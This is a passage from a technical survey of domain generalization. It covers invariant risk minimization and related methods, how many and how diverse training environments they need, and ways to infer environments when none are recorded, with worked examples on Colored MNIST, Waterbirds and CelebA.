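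DARE would not solve Colored MNIST either. When the relation between colour and label reverses, the variance of colour stays the same, so the adjusted feature still has the wrong sign. DARE suits changes in the scale or mixture of features, while SFB can handle a change in how a feature relates to the label. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes the practical benefits of unlabelled target data as mixed, which is unsurprising if methods make different assumptions about what has changed.

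### Unlabelled examples as context

A model can also adapt to the target without re-fitting if it receives other target inputs along with the one to classify. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for this called in-context risk minimization (ICRM). In training, the model receives a sequence of inputs from one environment and predicts each label from the current input and the unlabelled inputs before it. In the target, it predicts labels from the current and earlier inputs in the same way, and its weights stay fixed.

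With no context, ICRM behaves like ERM. Under the method's assumptions, it approaches the best classifier for a training environment as the context from that environment grows. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that context is useful when a single input doesn't reveal its environment, and that more inputs are needed when environments are more alike.

Colored MNIST shows why a new environment is harder. Colour and shape point to the same label in 65% of images in one training environment and 70% in the other, but in only 30% of test images. The context therefore contains the evidence that SFB uses. However, training on only the first two environments gives a model no incentive to learn how to interpret a 30% agreement rate.

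Gupta and colleagues' guarantee for new environments has a similar limit. It assumes Gaussian features and covers only targets that are closer to a training environment than to any training environment with its labels swapped. If we code shape and colour as +1 or −1 and compare their averages for each label, the Colored MNIST test environment is closer to a label-swapped training environment than to any original one, so it seems to fall outside the guarantee.

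Later work gives further reason for caution. Naim (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, gave models examples of a polynomial and asked them to predict its value at new points. The models were nearly perfect on data like their training data but did much worse when the inputs or the polynomials came from a different distribution, even though the examples were enough to identify the polynomial exactly.

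Labelled examples in the context can carry a spurious correlation. *Entangled by Design* (2026) found that models for tabular data then systematically rely on the wrong signal. The paper's remedy is to alter the examples to break the correlation, without changing the model.

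## How many environments are needed, and how different they must be

All the methods described so far for finding unstable features in recorded environments need the link between feature and label to change from one environment to another. If shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour agrees with it 85% of the time in each of two sets of digit images, no number of images will show which feature is spurious.

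The proof by Zhou and colleagues mentioned earlier makes this precise. In their model, the input has $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are stable. The stable part $X_{\text{inv}}$ determines the label up to noise, and the label then influences the unstable part:

$$Y = w^\top X_{\text{inv}} + \epsilon, \qquad X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)}\, Y + \eta^{(e)}$$

The entries of $\mu^{(e)}$ describe how strongly each unstable feature follows the label in environment $e$. To test a candidate subspace $V$, Zhou and colleagues compare the distribution of the label given the part of the input in $V$, and record the largest average difference between any two environments. The stable subspace always has a difference of zero. They prove in Corollary 4.7 that if $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every environment, no number of samples is enough to identify the stable subspace. The inputs and labels then have the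 same joint distribution in every environment, so every subspace has a difference of zero, including one made entirely of unstable features.

The corollary only rules out identification by comparing environments, so someone who knows that the colours were added afterwards can still discard them. Having more environments does not help in itself. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, random subsets of one large dataset all follow the same distribution, so splitting it into a hundred subsets adds no information about stability.

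### One environment more than the unstable dimensions

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al.) proves that, in the linear Gaussian model behind the ISR algorithms, the best solution to the IRM problem is the ideal stable classifier if and only if the number of environments $E$ is greater than the number of unstable dimensions $d_s$. The result assumes unlimited data in each environment and excludes some degenerate cases.

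A small case in that model shows what goes wrong with too few. There is one stable feature, which averages 1 for label +1, and there are two unstable features. All three have variance 1. The unstable features have these averages for label +1:

| | First unstable feature | Second unstable feature | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Environment 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Environment 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
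| New environment | −3 | −1 | −4 |

When training uses only the first two environments, each unstable feature changes between them, but the sum of these features doesn't. The best weight on the sum is the same in both environments, so the sum satisfies IRM's condition, and IRM keeps it because it predicts the label very well. The resulting classifier is 99.9% accurate in training and 1% accurate in the new environment. The stable feature alone would give 84.1% accuracy in both training and the new environment. ISR-Mean also keeps the sum, because it removes only the direction in which the averages differ. Ordinary training produces the same classifier as IRM, so using the environment records doesn't improve IRM's result here.

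The third environment makes the sum detectable because the sum averages 6 there instead of 4. A third environment with averages of 2 and 2 would not have helped, because the sum would still have averaged 4.

In general, we build a misleading feature by choosing $d_s$ weights, one for each unstable dimension, so that the combination looks the same in every environment. With $E$ environments, this imposes $E-1$ equations. If $E-1$ is smaller than $d_s$, there are more weights than equations, so some combination satisfies them all. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a classifier using such a combination does better on the IRM objective than the ideal stable classifier, because its extra information lowers the training loss.

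Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier proved a theorem for regression that requires $d - r + d/r$ environments, where $r$ is the number of dimensions the representation keeps. This can be far more than the later result requires. With five stable and five unstable features spread over $d = 1{,}000$ inputs, a representation of the five stable ones would need 1,195 environments under the earlier theorem and six under the later result. Arjovsky and colleagues called their theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Colored MNIST has essentially one unstable dimension, so two environments are also enough under the later result.

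#### Coincidences

Even the right number of environments can fail if they happen to match. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, give an example with a single unstable feature. The label has variance 1, and the feature equals $s$ times the label plus noise of variance 1. A regression of the label on the feature then has the coefficient

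$$\frac{s}{s^2+1}$$

which is 0.4 when $s = 0.5$ and also when $s = 2$. The feature follows the label four times as strongly in the second environment, but the coefficient doesn't move. A third environment with $s = 1$ would give 0.5.

The theorems exclude exact matches like this as degenerate cases, but near matches are more of a problem in practice. If the second environment had $s = 1.9$, the coefficients would be 0.400 and 0.412, and it would take nearly 5,000 examples per environment just to make the typical sampling error as small as the difference.

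#### Non-linear features

This count of environments assumes linear representations. For non-linear ones, Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the idea that each environment removes one degree of freedom is "simply wrong". They construct a classifier that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training data and all the features on other inputs. With 1,000 unstable dimensions, it can match the ideal stable classifier on all but one in a trillion training examples, so IRM's penalty is almost zero. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ERM classifier on nearly every input.

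The theorem proves that such a classifier exists and scores well on the IRM objective, but not that training a network would find it. The construction also needs training environments that hardly overlap, since the classifier must in effect recognize them.

### Enough environments and still the wrong predictor

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) raise the objection to overlap in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, where they found a different failure in a much simpler setting. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, shape and colour. Shape disagrees with the label at the same rate in every environment, while colour's error rate varies. They prove that any two environments with different colour error rates are enough to determine every predictor that is invariant across the whole family, so the failure is not caused by having too few environments.

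The practical version of IRM can still choose badly. In their example, shape is wrong 10% of the time, and colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The labels are +1 and −1, and the table gives the average of half the squared error:

| Colour's error rate | ERM | Exact IRM | Practical IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 25% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
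| 90% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Practical IRM relies on colour even more than ERM does, because its penalty only detects errors that rescaling all the outputs would reduce. Its predictor outputs 0.96 when shape and colour both indicate +1, and 0.29 when shape indicates +1 and colour indicates −1. The true average labels for these two cases are 0.95 and 0.38 in the first environment, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. The outputs are therefore slightly too high in the first case and too low in the second. These errors cancel, so no rescaling would help. Exact IRM checks the two cases separately, so it would detect that the average label in the second case changes from 0.38 to 0.50 between environments.

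Adding more environments doesn't fix this. The rescaling condition is linear in colour's error rate, so a predictor that satisfies it at two rates satisfies it at all of them. Kamath and colleagues found that practical IRM would produce the same predictor no matter how many training environments were added, as long as colour's error rate was below 28% in each new one.

This failure affects the predictor's confidence more than its decisions. All three predictors choose the label indicated by shape when shape and colour disagree, so each would be 90% accurate in the test environment. In experiments with real networks on the same version of Colored MNIST, practical IRM had about the same test loss as ERM, but it did clearly worse when the network processed shape and colour separately, as the two-bit model assumes.

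Kamath and colleagues also show that exact invariance is fragile. They took three environments from which IRM learns a good predictor and changed the error rates by at most 0.5 percentage points, as random sampling might. For example, shape's error rate became 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% instead of 25%. Imposing the practical condition exactly then left only the predictor that always outputs zero. A finite penalty can tolerate such small differences, but the user has to choose its strength.

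### Why some methods need only two environments

ISR-Cov needs only two environments because it assumes that the stable features have the same within-class covariance in every environment, and that the unstable features all share one variance, which differs between environments.

In the example with three features, suppose this variance is 1 in environment 1 and 4 in environment 2. The variance of the sum then rises from 2 to 8, so ISR-Cov removes the sum. The change helps IRM less, because IRM can switch to another combination. The first unstable feature minus 11 times the second has a mean of −8 and a variance of 122 in environment 1, and a mean of −32 and a variance of 488 in environment 2. The mean and variance both grow fourfold, so the best weight on the combination stays the same, and IRM accepts it. ISR-Cov would reject it because its variance changes.

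*Iterative Feature Matching*, by Chen and colleagues, makes a weaker assumption and needs more environments. The covariance matrix of the unstable features can be almost anything, as long as each environment adds random variation in every direction. In each round, the algorithm takes a few new environments, finds the largest set of directions along which their covariances match, and discards the other directions. A combination of unstable features may match by chance in one small group of environments, but it is unlikely to match again in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the unstable dimensions, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of $d_s$. Chen and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM can still fail on the same data when there are no more than $d_s$ environments.

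They mention that a simple algorithm could also work with a constant number of environments under this model, but describe it as extremely brittle and tied to the model. The method that needs the fewest environments is therefore not always the best one to use.

The requirements for 100 unstable features, including those of the ISR variants from Wang and colleagues, compare as follows:

| Method | Environments | What has to vary |
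|---|---|---|
| IRM and ISR-Mean | 101 | The class averages, in every unstable direction |
| ISR-Multiclass with three classes | 35 | The class averages, in different directions for different classes |
| Iterative Feature Matching | A multiple of log 100 | The covariances, at random in every unstable direction |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | One variance shared by all unstable features |

Kamath and colleagues' result that two environments are enough also depends on how smoothly the probabilities vary between environments. They consider families of environments controlled by a few parameters, such as colour's error rate, where inputs and labels can take only finitely many values. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters, meaning so smooth that their values over a short range determine their values everywhere, then almost any two environments are enough to determine all the exact invariances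 of the family. The result no longer holds if the probabilities are only continuous. Kamath and colleagues construct such a family, in which infinitely many training environments covering a quarter of the parameter's range are not enough to determine what is invariant over the rest.

A finite set of inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and an unstable grouping could look stable across the training environments only by chance. Continuous features can be combined in infinitely many ways, so someone can choose a combination that fits those particular environments, like the sum in the earlier example.

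#### Counting without any structure

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, drop all assumptions about how environments are related and assume only that the environments are drawn at random from some collection, and that at least one available classifier does reasonably well on all of them. They want a classifier whose error is below a threshold, say 30%, in nearly every new environment from the same collection.

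The number of environments needed depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of environments in which, for every subset, some classifier has an error below a fixed threshold by some margin $\alpha$ on each environment in the subset, and an error above the threshold on each of the others.

For example, take four classifiers: one follows shape, one follows colour, and the other two predict the opposite of each. Suppose shape is right 75% of the time everywhere, and colour is right 90% of the time in environment A and 10% in environment B. With a threshold of 30% and a margin of 4 points, the colour classifier does well only in A and its opposite only in B, while the shape classifier does well in both and its opposite does badly in both. The classifiers therefore cover all four subsets of the two environments. Three environments have eight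 subsets, too many for four classifiers to cover, so the dimension is 2.

In general, the dimension is at most a constant times $v\log(1/\alpha)$, where $v$ is the VC dimension of the classifiers, the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. Dwork and colleagues give cases that reach this bound, up to the constant. Minimizing the worst loss across the sampled environments achieves their guarantee. This method is much like group DRO with environments as groups.

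The result of Dwork and colleagues is consistent with the earlier finding that group DRO fails on Colored MNIST, because it covers only new environments from the same collection as the training ones. If that collection contains environments where the correlation between colour and label reverses, a random sample will eventually include one, and a predictor that relies on colour will then do badly in the worst case. In Colored MNIST, the reversal occurs only in the test set. IRM and ISR are aimed at this kind of problem, where the new environment is unlike any in training.

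### How different the environments are

Zhou and colleagues argue that diversity matters more than the number of environments, and they measure it with a separation parameter, $\gamma$. For each unstable feature $j$, let $\Delta_j(x)$ be the gap between its highest and lowest average across environments, among inputs whose stable part is $x$. Then

$$\gamma = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \Delta_j(X_{\text{inv}})^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}$$

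In this model, when the stable features and $w$ are scaled in the standard way, $\gamma$ is the largest difference between any two environments in a single entry of $\mu^{(e)}$.

Because of the maximum, one feature that changes a lot can make $\gamma$ large while other directions stay hidden. If we use the averages from the earlier table as $\mu^{(e)}$, the first two environments have $\gamma = 2$, yet nothing exposes the sum. Zhou and colleagues therefore also use a matrix that collects the differences between all pairs of environments:

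$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e<e'} \big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)^\top$$

Its smallest eigenvalue measures how much the environments vary in the direction where they vary least. For environments 1 and 2, the eigenvalues are 8 and 0, and the 0 corresponds to the direction of the sum. Adding environment 3 changes them to 12 and 4, although $\gamma$ is still 2.

Apart from rare cancellations, the stable subspace is identifiable if $\mathcal{F}$ has full rank, meaning that no eigenvalue is zero. There are $d-k$ unstable dimensions, and with $E$ environments the rank is at most $E-1$, so full rank requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, the same number as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem. Full rank is sufficient, but Zhou and colleagues note that fewer environments can be enough when the unstable variation has a simpler structure.

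#### The critical sample size

The results on the number of environments assume unlimited data. For finite data, Zhou and colleagues find a critical number of examples per environment, proportional to

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}$$

The product $k(d-k)$ is the number of values needed to specify a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space. When $n$ is well below $n^*$, every method has a large error on some problem of this type, but once $n$ is well above $n^*$, some method's average squared error falls in proportion to $1/(nE\gamma^2)$. The theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$ to be at least a constant times $\gamma^2$, which rules out hidden directions.

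Take 20 dimensions, 4 of them stable, and 20 environments. Leaving out the unknown constant, $\gamma = 0.2$ gives

$$\frac{4 \times 16}{20 \times 0.04} = 80$$

and $\gamma = 0.4$ gives 20. Doubling the separation cuts the data requirement by three quarters, from 1,600 examples in total to 400. Doubling the number of environments at the same separation halves the requirement per environment, but the total stays at 1,600.

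For a rough idea of what doubling involves, code colour and label in Colored MNIST as +1 or −1. With agreement rates of 80% and 90%, colour averages 0.6 and 0.8 for label +1. Rates of 75% and 95% would give 0.5 and 0.9, doubling the gap without changing the pooled data at all. (The theorem is about Gaussian features, so it doesn't strictly apply to this case.)

### When the search itself is too hard

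Even with enough data and sufficiently diverse environments, a computer may not be able to find the answer in a reasonable time. Gu and colleagues study linear regression in two environments where all the covariances are known exactly. The task is to decide whether any set of inputs has the same, non-zero regression coefficients in both. Checking one set is easy, but 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets. Testing the inputs one at a time is not enough, because an input's coefficient can depend on which others are in the regression.

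Finding an invariant set of inputs is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for all cases would also give fast algorithms for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The proof translates logic puzzles, which ask for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, into pairs of environments. Each solution to a puzzle corresponds to one invariant set. The problem stays hard even when the environments identify the right set and every wrong set produces clearly different coefficients, so more diverse environments don't remove the difficulty in the worst case.

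Zhou and colleagues reach a related conclusion about statistical data. They construct problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate number of examples, but that no efficient algorithm can solve, assuming that a certain sparse recovery task is hard. The task is to find a hidden direction that involves only a few of many inputs and predicts the label. Known results on finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network motivate this assumption, but Zhou and colleagues say that those results do not imply it.

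Their construction also provides only limited evidence about unstable features. It copies a sparse recovery problem into each environment and adds one unstable feature whose link to the label changes. That feature can be detected and removed quickly because its covariance with the label differs between environments. The hard part is finding the useful direction among the remaining inputs, which would be just as hard with one environment. The theorem of Gu and colleagues is more relevant to this topic because there the search for invariance is itself the hard part.

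Both results concern the worst case, and extra structure can make the problem tractable. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (2024) proves that a standard gradient method finds the causal model without searching through subsets when environments differ by additive interventions, which shift some variables without changing how the variables influence each other. Similarly, ISR is fast because its model reduces the search to an eigenvector calculation.

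Gu and colleagues also propose a compromise between the most predictive model and the invariant one. Their estimator fits one regression to the pooled data and penalizes each input according to how much predictions that involve it can vary between environments. One setting controls how many combinations of inputs the algorithm examines when computing the penalties. Another controls how strong the penalties are. Increasing it moves the result gradually from the most predictive model to the invariant one, so a user can keep part of the information in an unstable feature.

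### What the experiments tested

Zhou and colleagues tested how diversity between environments affects feature selection, using synthetic data with 20 features, usually including 4 stable ones. They scored the method by the share of its selected features that were truly stable. This score rose from 0.20 to 1.00 when they raised $\gamma$, the separation between environments, from 0.1 to 0.6. Choosing 4 of the 20 features at random would also score 0.20 on average, so at the lower separation the method did no better than chance.

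Increasing the number of samples from 200 to 2,000 raised the score from 0.70 to 1.00, and making the signal ten times stronger relative to the noise raised it from 0.75 to 0.93. These gains are smaller, but the starting scores were much higher, so the comparison doesn't prove that diversity is the most important factor.

The default setting also had only 4 environments and 16 unstable features, so the matrix $\mathcal{F}$ has rank at most 3, while the identification result and the sample-size theorem require rank 16. Recovery was still possible because the method only had to choose among individual features, whereas the theorems cover arbitrary combinations, such as the sum. This suggests that 4 diverse environments can be enough when the features are already separated. That is encouraging for named variables in a table, but less so for the internal features of a network.

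On harder synthetic data, exhaustive search matched the accuracy of the best efficient method with up to 27 times fewer samples. The search took little compute because there are only 4,845 ways to choose 4 features from 20. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 from 100. Zhou and colleagues designed these data to contain many features that look almost stable, and did not base them on their hardness proof, so the gap illustrates the theory but does not confirm it.

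For images, they compared settings labelled low and high diversity. Worst-group accuracies were as follows:

| Dataset | Change from low to high | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.8 | 54% to 76% | 61% to 84% |
| CelebA | Shared bias from 0.9 to 0 | 76% to 89% | 82% to 90% |
| Waterbirds | Shared bias from 0.9 to 0 | 68% to 84% | 74% to 86% |

Only the Colored MNIST experiment varies how diverse the environments are. For CelebA and Waterbirds, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they instead varied the strength of the bias the environments share. Removing that bias makes the problem easier for any method, and ERM, which ignores the environments, improved the most. IRM's lead over ERM shrank from 6 points to 1 on CelebA and from 6 to 2 on Waterbirds. We would expect the lead to grow if the environments had become more informative.

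Even on Colored MNIST, IRM's lead grew only from 7 points to 8. At $\gamma = 0$, the environments contain no information about which feature is unstable, so the 7-point lead there must come from something else, perhaps a general effect of IRM's penalty on training.

### Checking diversity before training

Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring diversity before choosing a method. For each feature $j$, compute its correlation with the label in every environment, and take the range:

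$$v_j = \max_e \hat\rho_j^{(e)} - \min_e \hat\rho_j^{(e)}$$

For images or text, they first train an ERM network and use the features from its second-to-last layer. Their overall measure is the median of the ranges. If the median is small, they recommend looking for more diverse environments before collecting more data from similar ones. If it is large but the sample size is well below the estimated $n^*$, they recommend collecting more data or reducing the number of dimensions.

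The check takes little computation and can reveal changes that regression coefficients miss. In Gu and colleagues' example of a coincidence, the coefficient is 0.4 in both environments, but the correlation rises from 0.45 to 0.89.

However, the median is hard to interpret on its own. On Colored MNIST, it was 0.12 for environments designed to have no diversity and 0.45 for diverse ones, so a median of 0.12 may mean there is no diversity. And if only one feature in ten is unstable, the median can be close to zero even though that feature changes a lot. Looking at the full list of ranges is therefore better.

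A large range doesn't prove that a feature is unstable either. Suppose the label equals a stable feature plus noise of variance 1. If the feature has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in another, its correlation with the label rises from 0.71 to 0.89, although the relation between them stays the same. Conversely, in the regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the correlation between the label and its unstable effect changes only from 0.976 to 0.988.

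The check also cannot detect combinations of unstable features that look stable. In the example with three environments, each of the two unstable features has a correlation with the label of 0.95 in one of the first two environments and 0.71 in the other, a range of 0.24, but their sum has a correlation of 0.94 in both. Such combinations are likely among a network's features, so comparing the class averages of all the features together, as ISR-Mean does, gives a better idea of how many directions the environments expose.

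## Choosing environments, and inferring them when none are recorded

Many datasets record several attributes that could define environments, such as the hospital, the year or the patient's age group. An attribute is useful if the unstable features relate to the label differently across its values, while the stable features' relation to the label stays the same.

Lin and colleagues turn this into two conditions in the paper that introduced ZIN, a method for finding environments with the help of recorded attributes. Let $Z$ be the attribute, $\rho(Z)$ a way of splitting the data by it, and $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ the uncertainty about the label that remains once the listed quantities are known. For the stable features $X_S$, every possible split must satisfy

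$$H(Y \mid X_S, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_S)$$

which is the earlier definition of stability, restated in terms of uncertainty. For each unstable feature, at least one split must lower the uncertainty by more than some positive amount. Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN needs both conditions, and that together with some technical assumptions they are enough.

### A split that leaves the bias unchanged

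An example from Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, has photographs of cats and dogs, taken in water or on grass and signed by one of two photographers. With every feature coded as +1 or −1, the correlations with the label are:

| Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Background | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Signature | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The split exposes the signature but not the background, which looks as stable as the animal. But each environment mixes two sources, one with cats in water and dogs on grass (90% of the photographs) and one with the reverse (10%). If the sources were separated, the background's correlation with the label would be 1 in the first and −1 in the second, so the data contain the necessary variation even though the recorded environments don't show it.

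### A split that changes the stable relation

Now suppose the task is to recognize tumours, and specialists write the labels at one hospital while trainees write them at the other. The tissue pattern agrees with the label 90% of the time at the first hospital and 70% at the second. The colour of the stain agrees 80% and 85% of the time. These invented figures give the following correlations:

| Feature | Specialists | Trainees |
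|---|---|---|
| Tissue pattern | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Stain colour | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The tissue pattern varies more than the stain, so a method that discards whatever varies most would discard the wrong feature.

Lin and colleagues advise against defining environments by any attribute that is a direct cause or effect of the label. The hospital is a cause in this example because it affects which label someone writes down. Treatment would be an effect. Suppose half of the patients are ill, a scan is right 75% of the time, and doctors treat 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones, whatever the scan shows. Among patients with a positive scan, 96% of the treated and 25% of the untreated are then ill. The correlation between scan and illness is 0.33 in both groups, so a table of correlations would not reveal this difference.

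This kind of failure is hard to test for because the first condition refers to the stable features, which are what we are trying to find. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes two partial checks. The first check tests whether any single input feature helps predict the environment, with a threshold of 0.05 nats of mutual information. The second tests whether the environment's link to the label disappears after accounting for an ERM model's predictions.

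Neither check is conclusive. Colored MNIST would fail the first, since both colours and all the digits are about equally common in its two training environments, yet penalizing differences in loss between those environments removes the reliance on colour. The tumour example could pass the second, because if half of the labels at each hospital are positive, the environment has no overall link to the label to begin with.

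If the stable relation changes, another option is to model the change. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, split the probability of the label given the inputs into a part that doesn't depend on the environment and a part that doesn't depend on the label. Under their assumptions, labelled training data and unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate this probability in a new environment.

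### Inferring environments from a biased model

Often there is no suitable attribute. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) notes that clinical datasets often lack reliable or relevant metadata. EIIL, the method from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, instead looks for the split that would most embarrass an existing model:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
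2. Give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and adjust these probabilities to make the IRM penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on the resulting environments with IRM or group DRO.

The quantity that the second step maximizes is

$$\left\| \nabla_{w}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \right\|_{w=1}$$

which measures how quickly the loss in environment $e$ would change if we rescaled the reference model's outputs.

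For example, suppose the reference model on Colored MNIST uses only colour and is 85% confident in every prediction, which matches colour's reliability in the pooled data. Making the model more confident would lower the loss on images where colour agrees with the label and raise it on the others. If the agreeing images are in one environment and the disagreeing ones in the other, applying the formula by hand gives slopes of −0.22 and +0.22. A random split gives zero in both environments because the two effects cancel.

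The best split therefore separates the reference model's right answers from its mistakes. Colour then agrees with the label in 100% of one environment and 0% of the other, while shape agrees in 75% of both. Colour agreement differs much less between the recorded environments (80% and 90%), which explains how EIIL could beat IRM in the original experiments (68.4% against 65.5%) without using them.

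The paper also describes a faster version for large datasets, which groups examples by the reference model's output, then puts the two labels in different environments within each group. It doesn't specify which label goes in which environment. If label 1 goes to environment 1 among the red digits and to environment 2 among the green ones, the environments separate the examples the reference model gets right from those it gets wrong. If label 1 always goes to environment 1, the environment is just the label, which makes even shape look unstable. The faster version happened to find the first kind of split on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, where EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%.

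On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6%. EIIL worked better on this dataset when its reference model was not fully trained, probably because networks learn the background early.

### Alternating between environments and features

EIIL never revises its reference model. Heterogeneous Risk Minimization (HRM), the method of Liu and colleagues, alternates between finding environments and finding stable features:

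1. Cluster the examples by how the features currently considered unstable relate to the label. Each cluster has its own predictor, and examples tend to go to the cluster whose predictor fits them best.
2. Treat the clusters as environments and select the features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.
3. Treat the remaining features as unstable, and repeat.

In the first round, all features count as unstable. Later rounds leave out the stable ones, so the clusters should differ more and more in the unstable relation.

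In one simulation, 95% of the training data had a strong spurious correlation and 5% had a weaker, reversed one. The largest error in any test environment was 0.690 for ERM, 0.683 for EIIL and 0.475 for IRM with the true environments. Repeating HRM's procedure reduced its largest error from 0.596 after one round to 0.463.

Liu and colleagues prove that ideal environments lead to the right features, and that the right features allow an ideal split, but these results don't show that the procedure will reach either one from a poor start. In a later classification test by Lin and colleagues, HRM was about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. HRM also selects among raw input variables, so it suits tables better than photographs. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends it to features derived from a neural network.

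### Searching for a split that defeats a classifier

In *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, Bao and Barzilay (2022) look for a way to split a dataset into training and test data so that a classifier trained on the first fails to generalize to the second. Their example uses photographs of polar bears and samoyeds, a white dog breed. If the training data has bears on snow and dogs on grass, a classifier can learn the background and then fail on test photographs of bears on grass.

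One network, the Splitter, uses each example's input and label to assign it to the training part or the test part. Another, the Predictor, trains from scratch on the training part and classifies the test part. The Splitter then learns to move correctly classified test examples into the training part and keep misclassified ones in the test part. The two networks repeat this until the gap between training and test accuracy stops growing.

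A split could also be hard for uninteresting reasons, such as too little training data or a label that appears only in the test part. To discourage this, one penalty keeps about 75% of the data in the training part, and another keeps the label proportions similar in both parts.

Unlike EIIL, Learning to Split measures mistakes on data the classifier has not trained on, and it repeatedly replaces the classifier. On MultiNLI, the classifier's test accuracy was 79.4% with a random split and 27.8% with the learned one. In the training part of the learned split, most sentences with negation words were contradictions, which is the dataset's known bias.

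Bao and Barzilay also tested whether such methods work when nobody has labelled the bias even in the validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Bias labels in validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 64.8 | 41.1 | 60.4 |
| EIIL | No | 64.5 | 41.7 | 64.7 |
| Learning to Split, then group DRO | No | 86.1 | 83.3 | 72.1 |
| EIIL | Yes | 78.7 | 77.8 | 70.0 |
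| Bias predictor, then group DRO | Yes | 88.2 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

EIIL loses most of its advantage over ERM without the validation labels, so much of its published success on these datasets depended on information it was supposed to do without. When those labels are available, a simpler method does better than EIIL. It trains a classifier on the validation data to recognize the bias, uses that classifier to label the training data, and then runs group DRO.

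XRM, which trains two networks to imitate each other's confident mistakes, avoids the problem by choosing the settings that change the most labels. Followed by group DRO, it reached 88.1% on Waterbirds without any bias labels. Pezeshki and colleagues report that it took 10 minutes on that dataset, compared with 20 hours for Learning to Split.

Learning to Split has two limitations that apply to most methods of this kind. If every polar bear in the data is on snow and every samoyed is on grass, no split can reveal the background as a spurious feature. Mislabelled examples are also a problem, as they are for PI, because the Splitter can create a large gap by putting them in the test part.

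### The assumption behind the inference

These methods all use nothing but inputs and labels, so they can't escape the symmetry between colour and digit shape. For two features $X_1$ and $X_2$, we can factor the same joint distribution in two ways:

$$P(X_1)\,P(Y \mid X_1)\,P(X_2 \mid X_1, Y) \;=\; P(X_2)\,P(Y \mid X_2)\,P(X_1 \mid X_2, Y)$$

On the left side, $X_1$ determines the label up to noise, and $X_2$ follows from both. The right side swaps their roles. In either case, environments could vary the last factor and still produce the same pooled data. Lin and colleagues base their impossibility theorem on this idea.

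What breaks the tie is usually an assumption that models learn the bias first. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, state it explicitly. Their method builds a tree of classifiers that sends correctly classified examples down an "easy" branch and misclassified ones down a "hard" branch. They assume that the first classifier's prediction matches the spurious attribute with probability $1-\epsilon$. If the attribute agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the data, the share of minority examples among the mistakes is

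$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

For $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this is 72%, although minority examples make up only 5% of the data. But the result depends heavily on the assumed $\epsilon$, and falls to 17% when $\epsilon = 0.2$. The formula also does not identify which attribute is spurious. If the first classifier followed the bird instead of the background, then by the same calculation its mistakes would mostly be images where the bird disagrees with the label.

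The assumption often holds on the usual benchmarks. The tree assigned 82% of the landbirds shown on water and 73% of the blond men to hard branches, and its worst-group accuracy matched or approached that of the best methods.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for a different sign of the bias, predictions that flip when the training inputs are perturbed. He argues that a fully trained network classifies the majority by a shared rule but fits each exception individually, which makes its predictions for the exceptions more fragile. Rebalancing the data based on these flips raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. The method doesn't require stopping training early, but it still assumes that the shared rule is the one to discard. This can fail, because a rare breed of cow could be an exception to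 a good rule about the shape of cows.

### Using side information

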